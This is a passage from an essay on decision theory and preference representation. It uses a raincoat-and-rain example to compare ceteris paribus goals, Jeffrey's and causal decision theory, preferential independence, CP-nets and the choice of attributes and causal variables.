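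To represent what the agent can do, Boutilier divides the atomic sentences into those she controls and those she doesn't, and assumes that an action changes one controllable sentence and nothing else. He calls this model of action naive. It also makes desirability depend again on which atomic sentences are chosen. If they are "coat on" and "rain", putting on the coat leaves the weather as it was. If they are "coat on" and "the coat suits the weather" (on in rain, off otherwise), putting on the coat while the second sentence keeps its truth value would have to change the weather. The facts about what the agent can do give a reason to reject this second list, but her preferences don't. A definition based on those facts also covers a narrower question, because a condition can be desirable even if nobody can do anything about it.

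Doyle and Wellman accept that Boutilier's approach is better at expressing preferences that hold by default. They say their own approach can express patterns that hold in every context, not only in the most likely one.

### Averages

Boutilier's agent has to be adventurous or cautious because it has no way of weighing how likely an outcome is against how good it is. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory of decision weighs the two by using numbers for both. The value of a condition A is the average value of the outcomes in which it is true, weighted by how probable each of them is if A is true:

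V(A) = the sum of P(ω | A) × u(ω) over all outcomes ω that satisfy A

Here P(ω | A) is the probability of ω given A, and u(ω) is the value of ω. The coat is desirable if V(coat on) is greater than V(coat off).

Suppose the dog has fleas, which leaves four outcomes. The last two rows of the table give the averages for two sets of probabilities.

| | Coat on | Coat off |
|---|---|---|
| In the rain | 1 | 0 |
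| Not in the rain | 2 | 3 |
| Average if the chance of rain is 0.8 either way | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Average if the chance of rain is 0.9 with the coat on and 0.1 with it off | 1.1 | 2.7 |

In the first case, wearing the coat is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 and not wearing it is worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so wearing it is desirable. More generally, if the chance of rain doesn't depend on the coat, wearing it is worth 1 more than not wearing it when it rains and 1 less when it doesn't, so wearing it is desirable whenever rain is more likely than not.

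In the second case, having the coat on is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1, and having it off is worth 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Wearing the coat is now undesirable, although it has the same effects as before. This could happen if she usually puts on her coat after hearing a bad forecast. Wearing it is then a sign of rain, so the news that she has it on is bad.

Jeffrey's definition doesn't depend on the description of outcomes. Each outcome keeps its value and probability under any list of attributes, so the averages stay the same. The definition also uses all the outcomes, including any without a partner in a matched pair.

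It instead needs a set of probabilities and a scale on which the sizes of the gaps between values are meaningful. If the three best of the eight outcomes were worth 12, 11 and 10 instead of 4.5, 3.5 and 3, the order would be the same. But the third of these, being out of the rain without a coat and with a flea-ridden dog, would be worth 10. With a 0.8 chance of rain, having the coat off would then average 2, and the coat would no longer be desirable.

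The probabilities can also affect desires in ways that sound strange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, in Jeffrey's theory, someone who has become wealthy and is certain of it may no longer desire to be wealthy, because learning that she is wealthy would not be news to her and so could not be good news.

Many philosophers think that good news is the wrong standard for choosing what to do. If a forecast gives a 0.9 chance of rain, the agent can't improve the weather by leaving her coat at home. Causal decision theory, the main rival to Jeffrey's, therefore uses the same chance of rain for both options. If that chance is 0.9, wearing the coat is worth 1.1 and going without it is worth 0.3, so she should wear it. If the chance is 0.1, wearing the coat is worth 1.9 and going without it is worth 2.7, so she should leave it at home.

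This advice seems right on both days. But the causal theory reaches it only by holding the weather equal while the coat changes, which Jeffrey's theory didn't do. In the causal theory, "all else" means whatever the agent's choice can't affect. Which facts those are depends on how the world works, not on which words the designer prefers, as with Boutilier's controllable sentences.

### Wanting and the question at hand

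A person can say "I want my coat" at the front door and "I don't want my coat" at the dinner table, and we don't assume that her tastes have changed. The philosophers Milo Phillips-Brown (2025) and Kyle Blumberg (2022) give accounts of "want" that treat desire as relative to a question or a set of alternatives.

In a simple version of this idea, the alternatives come from the conversation. At the door, with rain outside and a healthy dog, the alternatives are walking in the rain with the coat (2.5) or without it (1.5), so she wants the coat. At the table, the alternatives are sitting indoors with the coat (3.5) or without it (4.5), so she doesn't want it. If someone asks whether she wants a coat "in general", there may be no answer until they explain why they are asking. The agent's ranking and the conversation together determine what she wants, much as the ranking and Γ do in van Benthem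 and colleagues' logic, except that people rarely state the alternatives.

Experiments can partly test whether people's judgments follow any of these definitions. In 2009, researchers asked 30 people to rank eight menus and compare 31 pairs of them. They used the answers to compare four readings of statements such as "I prefer red wine to white". The *strong* reading is a form of dominance, and another is the "all else equal" reading. The *optimistic* reading compares the best outcomes on each side, and the *pessimistic* reading compares the worst. For the raincoat, the optimistic reading favours having the coat off (4.5 against 3.5), and the pessimistic reading favours having it on (1 against 0).

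This kind of experiment can show which reading best fits people's choices among menus, though thirty people is a small sample and food is only one subject. It can't show how people decide what to hold equal, because a menu is already divided into courses, and everyone will probably use that division. To find out, researchers would need outcomes that people can divide in more than one way. For example, they could describe the same jobs to one group by weekly pay and hours and to another by weekly pay and hourly rate, check that both groups ranked the jobs alike, and then ask whether higher weekly pay was desirable, all else equal.

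## Restructuring attributes until preferences are independent

Decision analysts often meet attributes like the raincoat, which is worth having in some circumstances and not in others. They usually respond by changing the list of attributes until each one is good or bad regardless of the values of the others. Wellman and Doyle suggest three ways to do the same for goals.

### Preferential independence

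The property analysts look for is *preferential independence*. Divide the attributes on a list into two groups, X and Y. Let x₁ and x₂ be any two combinations of values in the first group, and y₁ and y₂ any two in the second. As Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), in *CP-nets*, define it, X is preferentially independent of Y if, for every choice of the four,

x₁y₁ ≿ x₂y₁ exactly when x₁y₂ ≿ x₂y₂.

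If a set of attributes X is preferentially independent of the remaining attributes Y, the combinations in X have the same ranking whatever values Y takes, so an analyst has to ask about them only once. When the attributes are coat, rain and fleas, "in the rain" and "no fleas" are each preferentially independent of the other two attributes. "Coat on" isn't, because its ranking changes with the weather.

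Wellman and Doyle call their definition of a goal a form of preferential independence, but unlike the usual definition of independence, it allows a goal to matter in some circumstances and make no difference in others. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, describes a house buyer who would like a park or a swimming pool nearby, but who cares less about the pool if there is a park. Suppose she wants them only for exercise and either is enough. A pool is then an advantage if there is no park and makes no difference if there is one. Because it is never a disadvantage, having a pool nearby is a strict goal. But it isn't preferentially independent of the park, because "no pool is at least as good as a pool" is true near a park and false elsewhere.

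The definition of independence also assumes that every combination of values is possible, whereas the test for a goal skips any outcome without a partner. The definition applies to groups of attributes as well, so it covers trade-offs. With her coat on, the agent in the raincoat example would rather be in the rain with a healthy dog (2.5) than indoors with a flea-ridden one (2). With her coat off, she would rather be indoors with the flea-ridden dog (3 versus 1.5). So although rain and fleas are each independent of the other listed attributes, the two together are not independent of the coat.

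If every group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest, the attributes are *mutually preferentially independent*. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, explain that with three or more attributes this is the condition for an additive value function, which gives each attribute value a score and ranks outcomes by their total scores. (The theorem also relies on technical assumptions that a finite set of outcomes may not meet. Without them, an additive function still requires mutual independence, but mutual independence doesn't always guarantee one.)

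### How an analyst tests for it

Morton's practical test is to see whether someone can value one attribute without knowing the level of another. Smith and Dyer recommend two questions:

1. Do trade-offs between two attributes depend on the levels of the others?
2. Does the improvement from changing one attribute depend on the levels of the others?

The first question tests mutual preferential independence. The preferences of Morton's house buyer fail this test even if she still cares a little about the pool when there is a park, because she would pay more for a pool where there is no park.

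The second question tests for what decision analysts call *difference independence*, which makes sense only if the sizes of the gaps between values are meaningful. In the raincoat example, curing the dog adds 1.5 in every case, but coming in from the rain adds 3 if the agent has her coat off and only 1 if she has it on. The list of coat, rain and fleas therefore fails the second question as well as the first.

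An analyst who skipped both questions could give bad advice. Morton describes a common method of setting weights. The analyst asks the client to imagine a house that is as bad as possible in every respect and a fairy godmother who offers to improve one attribute at a time. The client says which improvement she would choose first and how much the others are worth by comparison. Suppose an analyst uses this method for coat, rain and fleas, starting from the worst outcome, in which the agent is in the rain without a coat and her dog has fleas. Being indoors would add 3, curing the dog 1.5 and wearing a coat 1. The total is 5.5 for being indoors in a coat with a healthy dog, and 4.5 without the coat. The first outcome is really worth only 3.5, so the analyst would wrongly advise her to wear a coat indoors.

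A list can also pass the first question and fail the second. In Smith and Dyer's example, the value of a life is its quality, times the square root of its length in years, times a term for how much the person consumes. No trade-off between two of these depends on the third, but a better quality of life is worth more to someone who will live longer. Because value is proportional to quality, a client asked which quality is halfway in value between 0.2 and 1 would say 0.6. In an additive function that ranked lives correctly, the halfway point would be about 0.45. To find it, the client would have to name the quality for which she would give up as many years to rise from 0.2 to it as to rise from it to 1. If she had 50 years to start with in each case, she would give up 40. Smith and Dyer doubt that people can do this in practice, and say that almost no analyst asks them to.

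Instead, analysts usually ask about each attribute separately, which is safe only if the answer to the second question is no. Smith and Dyer point out that many published applications never mention this assumption. One model they discuss used 134 attributes to compare 43 proposed systems for the US Air Force, and was described only as using standard techniques.

### Building the exception into the goal

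Wellman and Doyle first try writing the exception into the goal. The agent doesn't always want her coat on, but she does want to be "not in the rain, or wearing her coat". They replace "coat on" with this condition and a second one, "in the rain, or not wearing her coat", and keep rain and fleas on the list of attributes.

| Situation | Not in the rain, or coat on | In the rain, or coat off |
|---|---|---|
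| Indoors, coat off | yes | yes |
| Indoors, coat on | yes | no |
| In the rain, coat on | yes | yes |
| In the rain, coat off | no | yes |

The second condition is necessary because the first is true indoors whether or not she has her coat on. Without the second, outcomes worth 4.5 and 3.5 would have the same description in the list.

If we hold the weather, the fleas and the second condition equal, the first condition can change only in the rain. Its matched pairs are 2.5 against 1.5 and 1 against 0, so it is a strict goal. Wellman and Doyle mention only this result, but the other three attributes are also strict goals. The second condition can change only indoors, where its pairs are 4.5 against 3.5 and 3 against 2. Staying out of the rain has the pairs 4.5 against 2.5 and 3 against 1, and a healthy dog is better in every pair. The only outcome that achieves all four goals is the best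 one.

This list still has gaps, since only eight of its sixteen combinations are possible. The two new conditions can't both be false, for example. The list is easy to write here because the coat has only one exception. Each further exception would lengthen the condition, and Boutilier objected to putting exceptions into goals partly for this reason.

### Replacing the means with the end

The coat is useful because it keeps the agent dry, so Wellman and Doyle's second remedy is to make "I am dry" the goal. They describe this goal as a deeper expression of the preference for wearing a raincoat in the rain. Suppose again that she gets wet exactly when she is in the rain without a coat.

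Adding "dry" to the list of coat, rain and fleas is not enough. Coat and rain together determine whether she is dry, so no two outcomes differ only in dryness, and "dry" and "wet" are both goals only trivially. Adding "dry" also makes "coat off" a strict goal, as the earlier list with "getting wet" did.

Dryness can matter only if it replaces the coat as an attribute. With "dry", "in the rain" and "no fleas" as the attributes, dryness can change while the other two stay the same, and being dry is better in both pairs of outcomes that differ only in dryness (2.5 against 1.5, and 1 against 0). But she is always dry indoors, so the list no longer distinguishes between wearing a coat there and not wearing one. Outcomes worth 4.5 and 3.5 have the same description, as do outcomes worth 3 and 2. This list is not a framing, and a planner that used it would have no reason to take off an unneeded coat.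 If the designer also dropped rain and kept only "dry" and "no fleas", outcomes worth 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5 would all have the same description.

Morton includes completeness and non-redundancy among the requirements for a good set of criteria. The list here is redundant with the coat and incomplete without it. The designer can solve this by recognizing another of the agent's ends. She dislikes wearing a coat indoors, perhaps because it is hot, so the list also needs "not overdressed", which is true unless she is wearing a coat indoors.

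The attributes are now "dry", "not overdressed", "in the rain" and "no fleas". These are the same four as in the first remedy, because she is dry exactly when she is "not in the rain, or wearing her coat", and not overdressed exactly when she is "in the rain, or not wearing her coat". In this example, the first two remedies differ only in how someone arrives at the list. If she could also stay dry under an umbrella, "dry" would still express what she wanted, but the condition about the coat would need another exception.

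### Tracing a dependency to its cause

Wellman and Doyle take the second remedy from the decision analyst Ralph Keeney. In *Analysis of Preference Dependencies among Objectives* (Keeney, 1981), he proposes that analysts first find out why a preference for one attribute depends on another, then divide the attributes into components or replace them with a set that has fewer dependencies. This makes it easier to put numbers on the preferences.

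With the coat, the problem is that a single attribute has two effects, one useful in the rain and one unpleasant indoors. Dividing it into "dry" and "not overdressed" gives each effect its own attribute. According to Morton, the park and the pool both serve a more fundamental value, having somewhere to exercise, so he replaces the two attributes with that one. This works if exercise is the buyer's only reason for wanting them. If she also wants somewhere to walk her dog, a house near a park and a house near a pool would have the same description even though she prefers the first.

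In another of Morton's examples, the attributes are a house's size and price, and his preference for size depends on price because of something that isn't on the list. He imagines that a larger house would be worth more to him if it were cheap, because he could afford to give parties in it. At a higher price, the extra rooms would only be more to clean. Following Keeney's approach, an analyst could replace size with "parties" and "time spent cleaning". Price would then count only for whatever else Morton would do with the money.

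How far to follow the chain from means to ends depends on the decision. *Value Focused Thinking: A Chapter by Chapter Summary*, an online account of a later book by Keeney, distinguishes means objectives from ends objectives and notes that an end in one decision may be a means in another. A department that regulates car exhausts might treat clean air as its end, while a health ministry would value it as a means to fewer illnesses.

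An analyst who kept asking why would eventually reach something like "she is well off". A list with that as its only attribute has no dependencies, but it is useless because the analyst could fill it in only by already knowing how the agent ranks every outcome. Morton distinguishes between criteria, which express what a person wants, and attributes, which someone can identify from a description of the options. "Dry" is both close to what the agent wants and something anyone can check.

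Combining attributes can also go too far. Health economists measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, which multiply the length of a life by its quality. Morton explains that they don't add the two because a sum would count quality even for a life extension of zero length, which has no value. The product turns two interacting attributes into one, but it also treats ten years in full health and twenty years at half quality as equal. The client in Smith and Dyer's example would prefer the ten years if her consumption were the same in both lives. Her values use the square root of length, so the shorter life scores about 3.2 and the longer one about 2.2.

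### A list with fixed weights

For the raincoat, we can remove the gaps as well as the dependencies. "Dry" and "not overdressed" are both true exactly when the coat suits the weather. If we replace both with the single attribute "suits the weather", we get the exact framing mentioned earlier, in which fixed weights reproduce all eight values.

| Value | Not in the rain (2) | Coat suits the weather (1) | No fleas (1.5) |
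|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3.5 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This list passes both of Smith and Dyer's tests. Getting out of the rain now adds 2 in every matched pair, where it used to add 1 or 3, because the pairs have changed. If the coat suits the weather before the agent comes in, it must also suit the weather afterwards, so she has to take it off at the door. The fairy godmother's method also gives the right answers. Starting from the worst outcome, the three improvements are worth 2, 1 and 1.5, which add up to the best outcome's value of 4.5.

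The new list also makes the goals more informative. The attributes coat, rain and fleas gave only two goals, which ranked ten of the 28 pairs of outcomes. All three new attributes give strict goals, and together these rank 19 pairs. The other nine pairs are trade-offs, in which each outcome achieves a goal that the other doesn't.

Because the attributes are mutually independent, the agent's answers to three questions settle all nine comparisons. She would rather stay out of the rain than have a dog without fleas, and she would rather have a dog without fleas than a coat that suits the weather. Each answer holds whatever value the remaining attribute takes, and together they imply that staying out of the rain also matters more to her than the coat. The third question is whether she would give up staying out of the rain to have both of the others, and she would (2.5 against 2). With the original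 list, an analyst would have to ask about rain and fleas twice, once with the coat on and once with it off.

For a planner to use this list, the designer has to describe how each action affects both attributes. For example, when the agent walks indoors in her coat, she gains 2 for being out of the rain and loses 1 because the coat no longer suits the weather. The next section discusses whether independence picks out one list as the right one.

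### Conditional preference networks

Wellman and Doyle's third remedy keeps the coat as an attribute but limits the outcomes that the goal covers. Coat and fleas are enough to distinguish the four outcomes in the rain, and all their combinations are possible. "Coat on" is a strict goal among those outcomes, and "coat off" is a strict goal among the four indoor outcomes. The agent has to state both goals, because a planner can't use the first when the agent is indoors.

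A *conditional preference network*, or CP-net, records such statements systematically. For each variable (another word for an attribute), the user first names its *parents*, the other variables that affect her preferences about it. For each combination of the parents' values, she then ranks the variable's values, all else equal. Once the parents' values are fixed, the variable must be preferentially independent of all the remaining variables.

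The network for coat and rain has one arrow, from parent to child:

in the rain → coat

| Variable | Parent | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| In the rain | none | no rather than yes |
| Coat | in the rain | on rather than off in the rain; off rather than on indoors |

These three preferences are enough to rank all four combinations. To see this, start from the worst one and improve a single variable at a time:

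1. She is in the rain with her coat off.
2. Putting the coat on is an improvement, because she prefers it on in the rain.
3. Coming indoors with the coat still on is an improvement, because she prefers to be out of the rain.
4. Taking the coat off is an improvement, because she prefers it off indoors.

If the dog has fleas, the values along the way are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (1999), in *Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements*, give an example of the same form and call the result somewhat surprising. Nobody has said whether staying out of the rain matters more than having the right clothes, yet the network ranks being indoors in an unneeded coat above being in the rain in a needed one. In general, it treats violating a parent's preference as worse than violating its child's.

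That priority comes from the claim that "in the rain" has no parents, which means that the agent prefers to be indoors even if her coat stays on. This would be false if staying out of the rain were worth only 0.5 to her, since being in the rain with the coat on would be worth 1 and being indoors with it on only 0.5. Each variable would then be a parent of the other. Boutilier and colleagues describe such a two-variable cycle, in which the user wants the variables to match. Neither matching combination can be improved by a single change, and the network doesn't rank one above the other. A network without cycles always fits at least one preference order and has exactly one best outcome, but some networks with cycles fit no preference order.

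Adding "no fleas" as a variable without parents extends the network to all eight outcomes, and it ranks 22 of the 28 pairs. In each of the other six, one outcome has a dog without fleas and the other has a better combination of coat and weather. If we replace "coat" with "coat suits the weather", the network loses its arrow and becomes simpler, but it ranks only 19 pairs. The three lost pairs compare being indoors in an unneeded coat with being in the rain in a needed one, a preference that only the first network records.

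Longer chains can still leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. In one example in *CP-nets*, a diner prefers meat to fish as a main course. He prefers fish soup before meat and vegetable soup before fish, with white wine if the soup is fish and red if it is vegetable. These preferences rank 27 of the 28 pairs of dinners. They don't rank vegetable soup, fish and red wine against vegetable soup, meat and white wine. The first dinner has the wrong main course, and the second has the wrong soup and the wrong wine. The network doesn't determine whether one violation higher in the chain is worse than two lower down.

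Boutilier and colleagues assume a given set of features over which the person has preferences, and they treat every combination of values as an outcome. Suppose a designer lists coat, rain and "dry" as variables, and the agent states that she prefers dry to wet, all else equal. One of the improvements would then take her from being wet in the rain without a coat to being dry in the rain without a coat, which is impossible. A chain of improvements that passed through this outcome could support conclusions about possible ones, as could the invented outcomes that someone might use to fill the gaps in a framing. A network can record that the coat depends on the weather only if someone has already included both as variables.

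### Where the attributes come from

*The Local Geometry of Multiattribute Tradeoff Preferences* (McGeachie, 2007) describes how, in traditional decision analysis, the analyst begins by interviewing the client about which attributes matter. Tests of independence and questions about weights come later. Morton suggests first asking what would distinguish a good choice from a bad one. He also warns that people are often unsure of their own objectives, even in decisions that matter a great deal to them. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) traces the idea of listing what matters to a 1772 letter in which Benjamin Franklin advised Joseph Priestley to weigh up pros and cons.

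A client who forgets to list an attribute may give inconsistent answers, depending on which attribute it is. If the agent in the raincoat example forgot to list the dog, her answers about coat and rain would still be consistent, because fleas change desirability by the same amount in every case. If she left out the rain, she would say on some days that she wanted her coat and on others that she didn't. So answers that change for no apparent reason are a sign that an attribute is missing from the list.

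McGeachie wants to let people start with an incomplete list of attributes. In his example, a man called Mike shops for a laptop with the help of a program. Mike first says that he prefers a slower machine at $1,500 to a faster one at $2,000. After seeing some expensive models, he adds that weight matters more than price, and later he realizes that he also has to decide on a screen size. Mike discovers his attributes by looking at options, which is probably closer to how most people shop than a formal interview. But the sellers' descriptions already listed price, speed, weight and screen size, so he only had to recognize them.

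A program can also start from a ranking and work out the preferences behind it. In *From Preferences over Objects to Preferences over Concepts*, Obiedkov asks why someone who chooses a strawberry over an apple might also choose a raspberry over a pear. The reason may be that they prefer red berries to fruit from trees. Obiedkov's method takes a ranking of objects and a table of their attributes, and finds the preferences between sets of attributes that fit the ranking. It also finds what else must be equal for each preference to hold.

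In his example, a diner ranks five lunches. Every lunch with vegetables is better than every lunch with pork, so that preference is unconditional. Ice cream is better than chocolate mousse among the lunches that start with pumpkin soup, but not in every comparison. Given the eight raincoat outcomes described by coat, rain and fleas, the method would find that having the coat on in the rain is better than having it off, provided that fleas stay equal. It would recover the third remedy from the ranking alone, but not the second, because "dry" would not be in the table.

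The numbers a program derives from stated preferences also depend on the features used to state them. McGeachie and Doyle (2002), in *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, draw a graph with an arrow from each outcome to every outcome that a stated preference ranks directly below it. One of their methods scores an outcome by the length of the longest path down from it. Applied to the network for coat, rain and fleas, this method gives the best outcome 4 and the worst 0. It gives equal scores to the outcomes worth 3.5 and 3, to those worth 2.5 and 2, and to those worth 1.5 and 1, because the agent's stated preferences don't rank the outcomes in each pair. If she had stated her preferences with "coat suits the weather" in place of the coat, the best outcome would score 3, and the outcomes worth 2, 1.5 and 1 would all score 1.

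Sometimes a person cares about an attribute that only she has a name for. The agent might say that she likes to be "properly dressed", which no weather report or inventory of coats would list. An analyst could find out what she means by asking her to judge examples. She would say she is properly dressed with a coat in the rain or without one indoors, but not in the other two cases. Those four answers define "the coat suits the weather", provided that nothing else affects her judgement. If the dog might affect it, she would have to judge all eight outcomes. An analyst who only wanted to help her choose between two plans could ask about just their two results.

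## Why independence does not single out one list of attributes

Restructuring the raincoat example gave the attributes "not in the rain", "coat suits the weather" and "no fleas", each of which is desirable whatever values the others take. Any agent who ranks her outcomes without ties has at least one list in which every attribute is a strict goal. She may have several, in which case independence cannot decide which conditions count as goals.

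### Attributes from binary digits

The following construction is original and uses only the ranking. If the number of outcomes is a power of two (2, 4, 8 and so on), they can be numbered in binary from worst to best, starting at 0. Eight outcomes, for example, run from 000 to 111. Each digit is then a yes-or-no attribute, with 1 for yes.

This framing is exact, because every combination of n digits is one of the numbers from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. Every digit is also a strict goal. The two outcomes in a matched pair differ in only one digit, so the outcome with the 1 has the higher number, and a higher number means a better outcome. The digits are even mutually preferentially independent, since weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on add up to each outcome's number. (If the number of outcomes isn't a power of two, the same method gives a framing with gaps, and every digit is still a strict goal.)

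Suppose first that the state of the dog is fixed, which leaves four outcomes:

| Outcome | Number | Twos digit | Ones digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors, coat off | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Indoors, coat on | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| In the rain, coat on | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| In the rain, coat off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The twos digit is 1 exactly when the agent is out of the rain, and the ones digit is 1 exactly when her coat suits the weather. So a procedure that uses no information about coats or rain produces the same attributes an analyst would find by asking why she wants a coat.

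With four outcomes, independence does single out one list of attributes. If both attributes are goals in an exact framing, the best outcome achieves both, the worst achieves neither, and each of the other two achieves one. Only one list of two yes-or-no attributes fits that description.

With the dog included, the digits look quite different:

| Value | Outcome | Fours digit | Twos digit | Ones digit |
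|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | Indoors, coat off, no fleas | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.5 | Indoors, coat on, no fleas | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Indoors, coat off, fleas | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.5 | In the rain, coat on, no fleas | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Indoors, coat on, fleas | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | In the rain, coat off, no fleas | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | In the rain, coat on, fleas | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | In the rain, coat off, fleas | 0 | 0 | 0 |

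The fours digit is 1 in the four best outcomes, a condition that has no ordinary name. One can describe all three digits using the attributes from the restructured list:

- The fours digit is 1 when at least two of these hold: she is out of the rain, her coat suits the weather, the dog has no fleas.
- The twos digit is 1 when at least two of these hold: she is out of the rain, her coat *doesn't* suit the weather, the dog has no fleas.
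- The ones digit is 1 when at least two of these hold: she is out of the rain, her coat suits the weather, the dog *has* fleas.

An unsuitable coat counts towards the twos digit, and fleas count towards the ones digit. Yet both digits are strict goals for an agent who dislikes unsuitable coats and fleas.

### How many lists pass

In eight of the 840 exact lists of three yes-or-no attributes, all three attributes are strict goals (once "yes" stands for the better value). We can number the goals 1, 2 and 3 so that achieving only goal 1 is worse than achieving only goal 2, which is worse than achieving only goal 3. The ranking from worst to best must then begin with the outcome that achieves nothing, followed by "only 1" and "only 2". If "only 3" comes next, the three outcomes that achieve two goals can follow in any order, which gives six rankings. If "1 and 2" comes next, "only 3" must follow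 it, and the other two outcomes that achieve two goals can come in either order, which gives two more.

Mutual preferential independence is more demanding. Since "only 1" is worse than "only 2", "1 and 3" must also be worse than "2 and 3", and the same goes for the other pairs of goals. Two lists still meet this condition, the restructured list and the binary digits, but they differ in one trade-off. On the restructured list, the agent would give up her most important goal, staying out of the rain, to achieve the other two, whereas on the list of digits, the fours digit outweighs the other two together.

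The number of lists that pass grows quickly, from 14 for sixteen outcomes to 546 for thirty-two. Mathematicians worked out these figures while studying how people might rank events by probability. Finding independent attributes is easy for anyone who already has the whole ranking, and to that extent Wellman and Doyle were right to think their remedies for dependent preferences were straightforward. But the ranking doesn't give a reason to prefer one independent list to another.

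The sizes of the gaps between values, if they are meaningful, could give a reason to single out one list. On the restructured list, fixed weights of 2, 1 and 1.5 reproduce all eight values. No fixed weights work for the digits, because changing the fours digit from 0 to 1 adds 2.5 in some pairs and 2 in others. When no two outcomes have the same value, at most one list of yes-or-no attributes can reproduce the values with fixed weights. The smallest weight must be the gap between the worst outcome and the next worst. Going up the ranking from there, each value is either a sum of weights already found or a new weight, so the values determine both the weights and which outcomes each weight applies to.

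But the restructured list passes this test only because the illustrative values came from adding 2, 1 and 1.5. If the outcomes were worth the whole numbers from 0 to 7, the agent's order would be the same, but the digits would pass and the restructured list would fail. If the outcome worth 2.5 were worth 2.6, no list of three yes-or-no attributes would pass. Wellman and Doyle define a goal using only the order, so their definition can't depend on any of these differences.

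### What analysts ask of an attribute

Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, complain that people usually give too little thought to choosing attributes. They say a good attribute should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable.

The fours digit fits some of these words fairly well in their ordinary senses. It is clear which outcomes have it, and anyone who can check the weather, the coat and the dog can work out whether it is 1. It is less direct, because the agent cares about being out of the rain, having a suitable coat and having a healthy dog, and the digit only records whether she has at least two of the three. The twos digit is also hard to understand. A client would probably be puzzled if an analyst asked how much she would pay for at least two of a dry place to stand, an unsuitable coat and a dog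 without fleas.

An analyst who used these standards would therefore reject the digits. But "coat on" easily meets the standards, since anyone can see whether she is wearing a coat, so the five properties alone give no reason to replace it with "coat suits the weather". In this example, the analyst needs both independence and Keeney and Gregory's properties to arrive at the restructured list.

Keeney and Gregory also start from objectives, and use attributes to clarify what each objective means and to measure how well an option achieves it. An analyst who knows that the agent wants suitable clothing can ask how best to measure suitability. But someone who has only the agent's ranking, and wants to find out what her objectives are, has to choose attributes before knowing which objectives they should measure.

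### Changing one thing at a time

Scientists who look for causes have a similar problem, because different sets of variables can lead them to different causal conclusions. *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* (Rice, 2024) lists and criticizes seven criteria that the philosopher James Woodward proposed for choosing variables. One is that it should be possible, at least in principle, to manipulate each variable independently of the values of the others. Others are that there should be a clear answer about what would happen if someone changed the variable, and that changing it should have unambiguous effects.

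Here is how many attributes the agent's actions change on three lists:

| Action | Coat, rain, fleas | Not in the rain, coat suits the weather, no fleas | Binary digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting the coat on or taking it off | 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| Going in or out without changing the coat | 1 | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Treating the dog | 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 |

The original list of coat, rain and fleas does best by this criterion. On the restructured list, going indoors changes two attributes unless the agent also changes her coat. On the list of digits, treating the dog changes one attribute if her coat is off and two if it is on. The criterion conflicts with independence because it favours the list on which neither "coat on" nor "coat off" is a goal.

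Whether an action changes only one thing can depend on the description. Spirtes's *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* shows this with two particles on a line. One can describe them by their positions or by two other quantities, C and D, where C is twice the first position plus the second, and D is the first position plus twice the second. Each description determines the other.

Suppose the positions are 2 and 3, so that C is 7 and D is 8. Moving only the first particle, to 0, changes C to 3 and D to 6. Changing C to 4 while keeping D at 8 requires moving both particles, the first to 0 and the second to 4. An action that is local in one description is non-local in the other, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either description.

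Physics doesn't treat the two lists alike, because the particles are in different places. To change C while holding D constant, something would have to move both particles at the same moment by coordinated amounts. Spirtes notes that no reliable mechanism could do this without a signal faster than light. The raincoat is a similar case, because the agent can take off her coat without affecting the weather.

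Spirtes doubts that this reasoning extends very far. Psychological and social properties, such as a person's intelligence and personality or a country's output and inflation, don't occupy separate regions of space. Researchers often don't know which variable an action changes, either. A law or a drug may affect a mixture of the variables researchers have named.

For example, doctors once measured only total cholesterol, the sum of LDL, which causes heart attacks, and HDL, which prevents them. A change in the total can therefore have opposite effects, depending on which kind changes, and *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* concludes that the total is unsuitable as a cause in a study of heart attacks. Lowering the total would also be a troublesome goal, because a lower total is desirable if LDL falls and HDL stays the same, but undesirable if HDL falls and LDL stays the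 same.

Spirtes considers two unconnected yes-or-no variables and a third that records whether they have the same value. Changing the third means changing one of the original two while holding the other constant, and the choice of which to hold constant determines which one changes. "The coat suits the weather" has the same ambiguity. If the list of attributes contains "in the rain", the agent makes her coat suit the weather by putting it on or taking it off, but if the list contains "coat on" instead, she has to go in or out.

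Both lists are exact once fleas are added, but they differ on whether "the coat suits the weather" is a goal. It is a strict goal when rain and fleas are held equal, but not a goal at all when coat and fleas are held equal, since a coat that has to stay on suits the weather only if she goes out in the rain. So the attribute that made the agent's preferences independent does so only when combined with certain other attributes.

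Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends Spirtes's result to a general class of linear causal models. He notes that the result suggests there is no "correct" set of causal variables, then examines how far the possibility of intervening or a preference for simpler causal systems can help to choose one. Simplicity wouldn't decide between the two lists in the coat example, because the original list gives simpler actions and the restructured list gives simpler preferences.

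### Natural properties

Eberhardt's title refers to "grue", a colour the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented. Something is grue if it is green and people first examine it before a certain date, or if it is blue and they don't. Most people feel that green is a real property and grue is a trick. David Lewis developed this thought in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), arguing that some properties are more natural than others and that the most natural ones mark real similarities between things.

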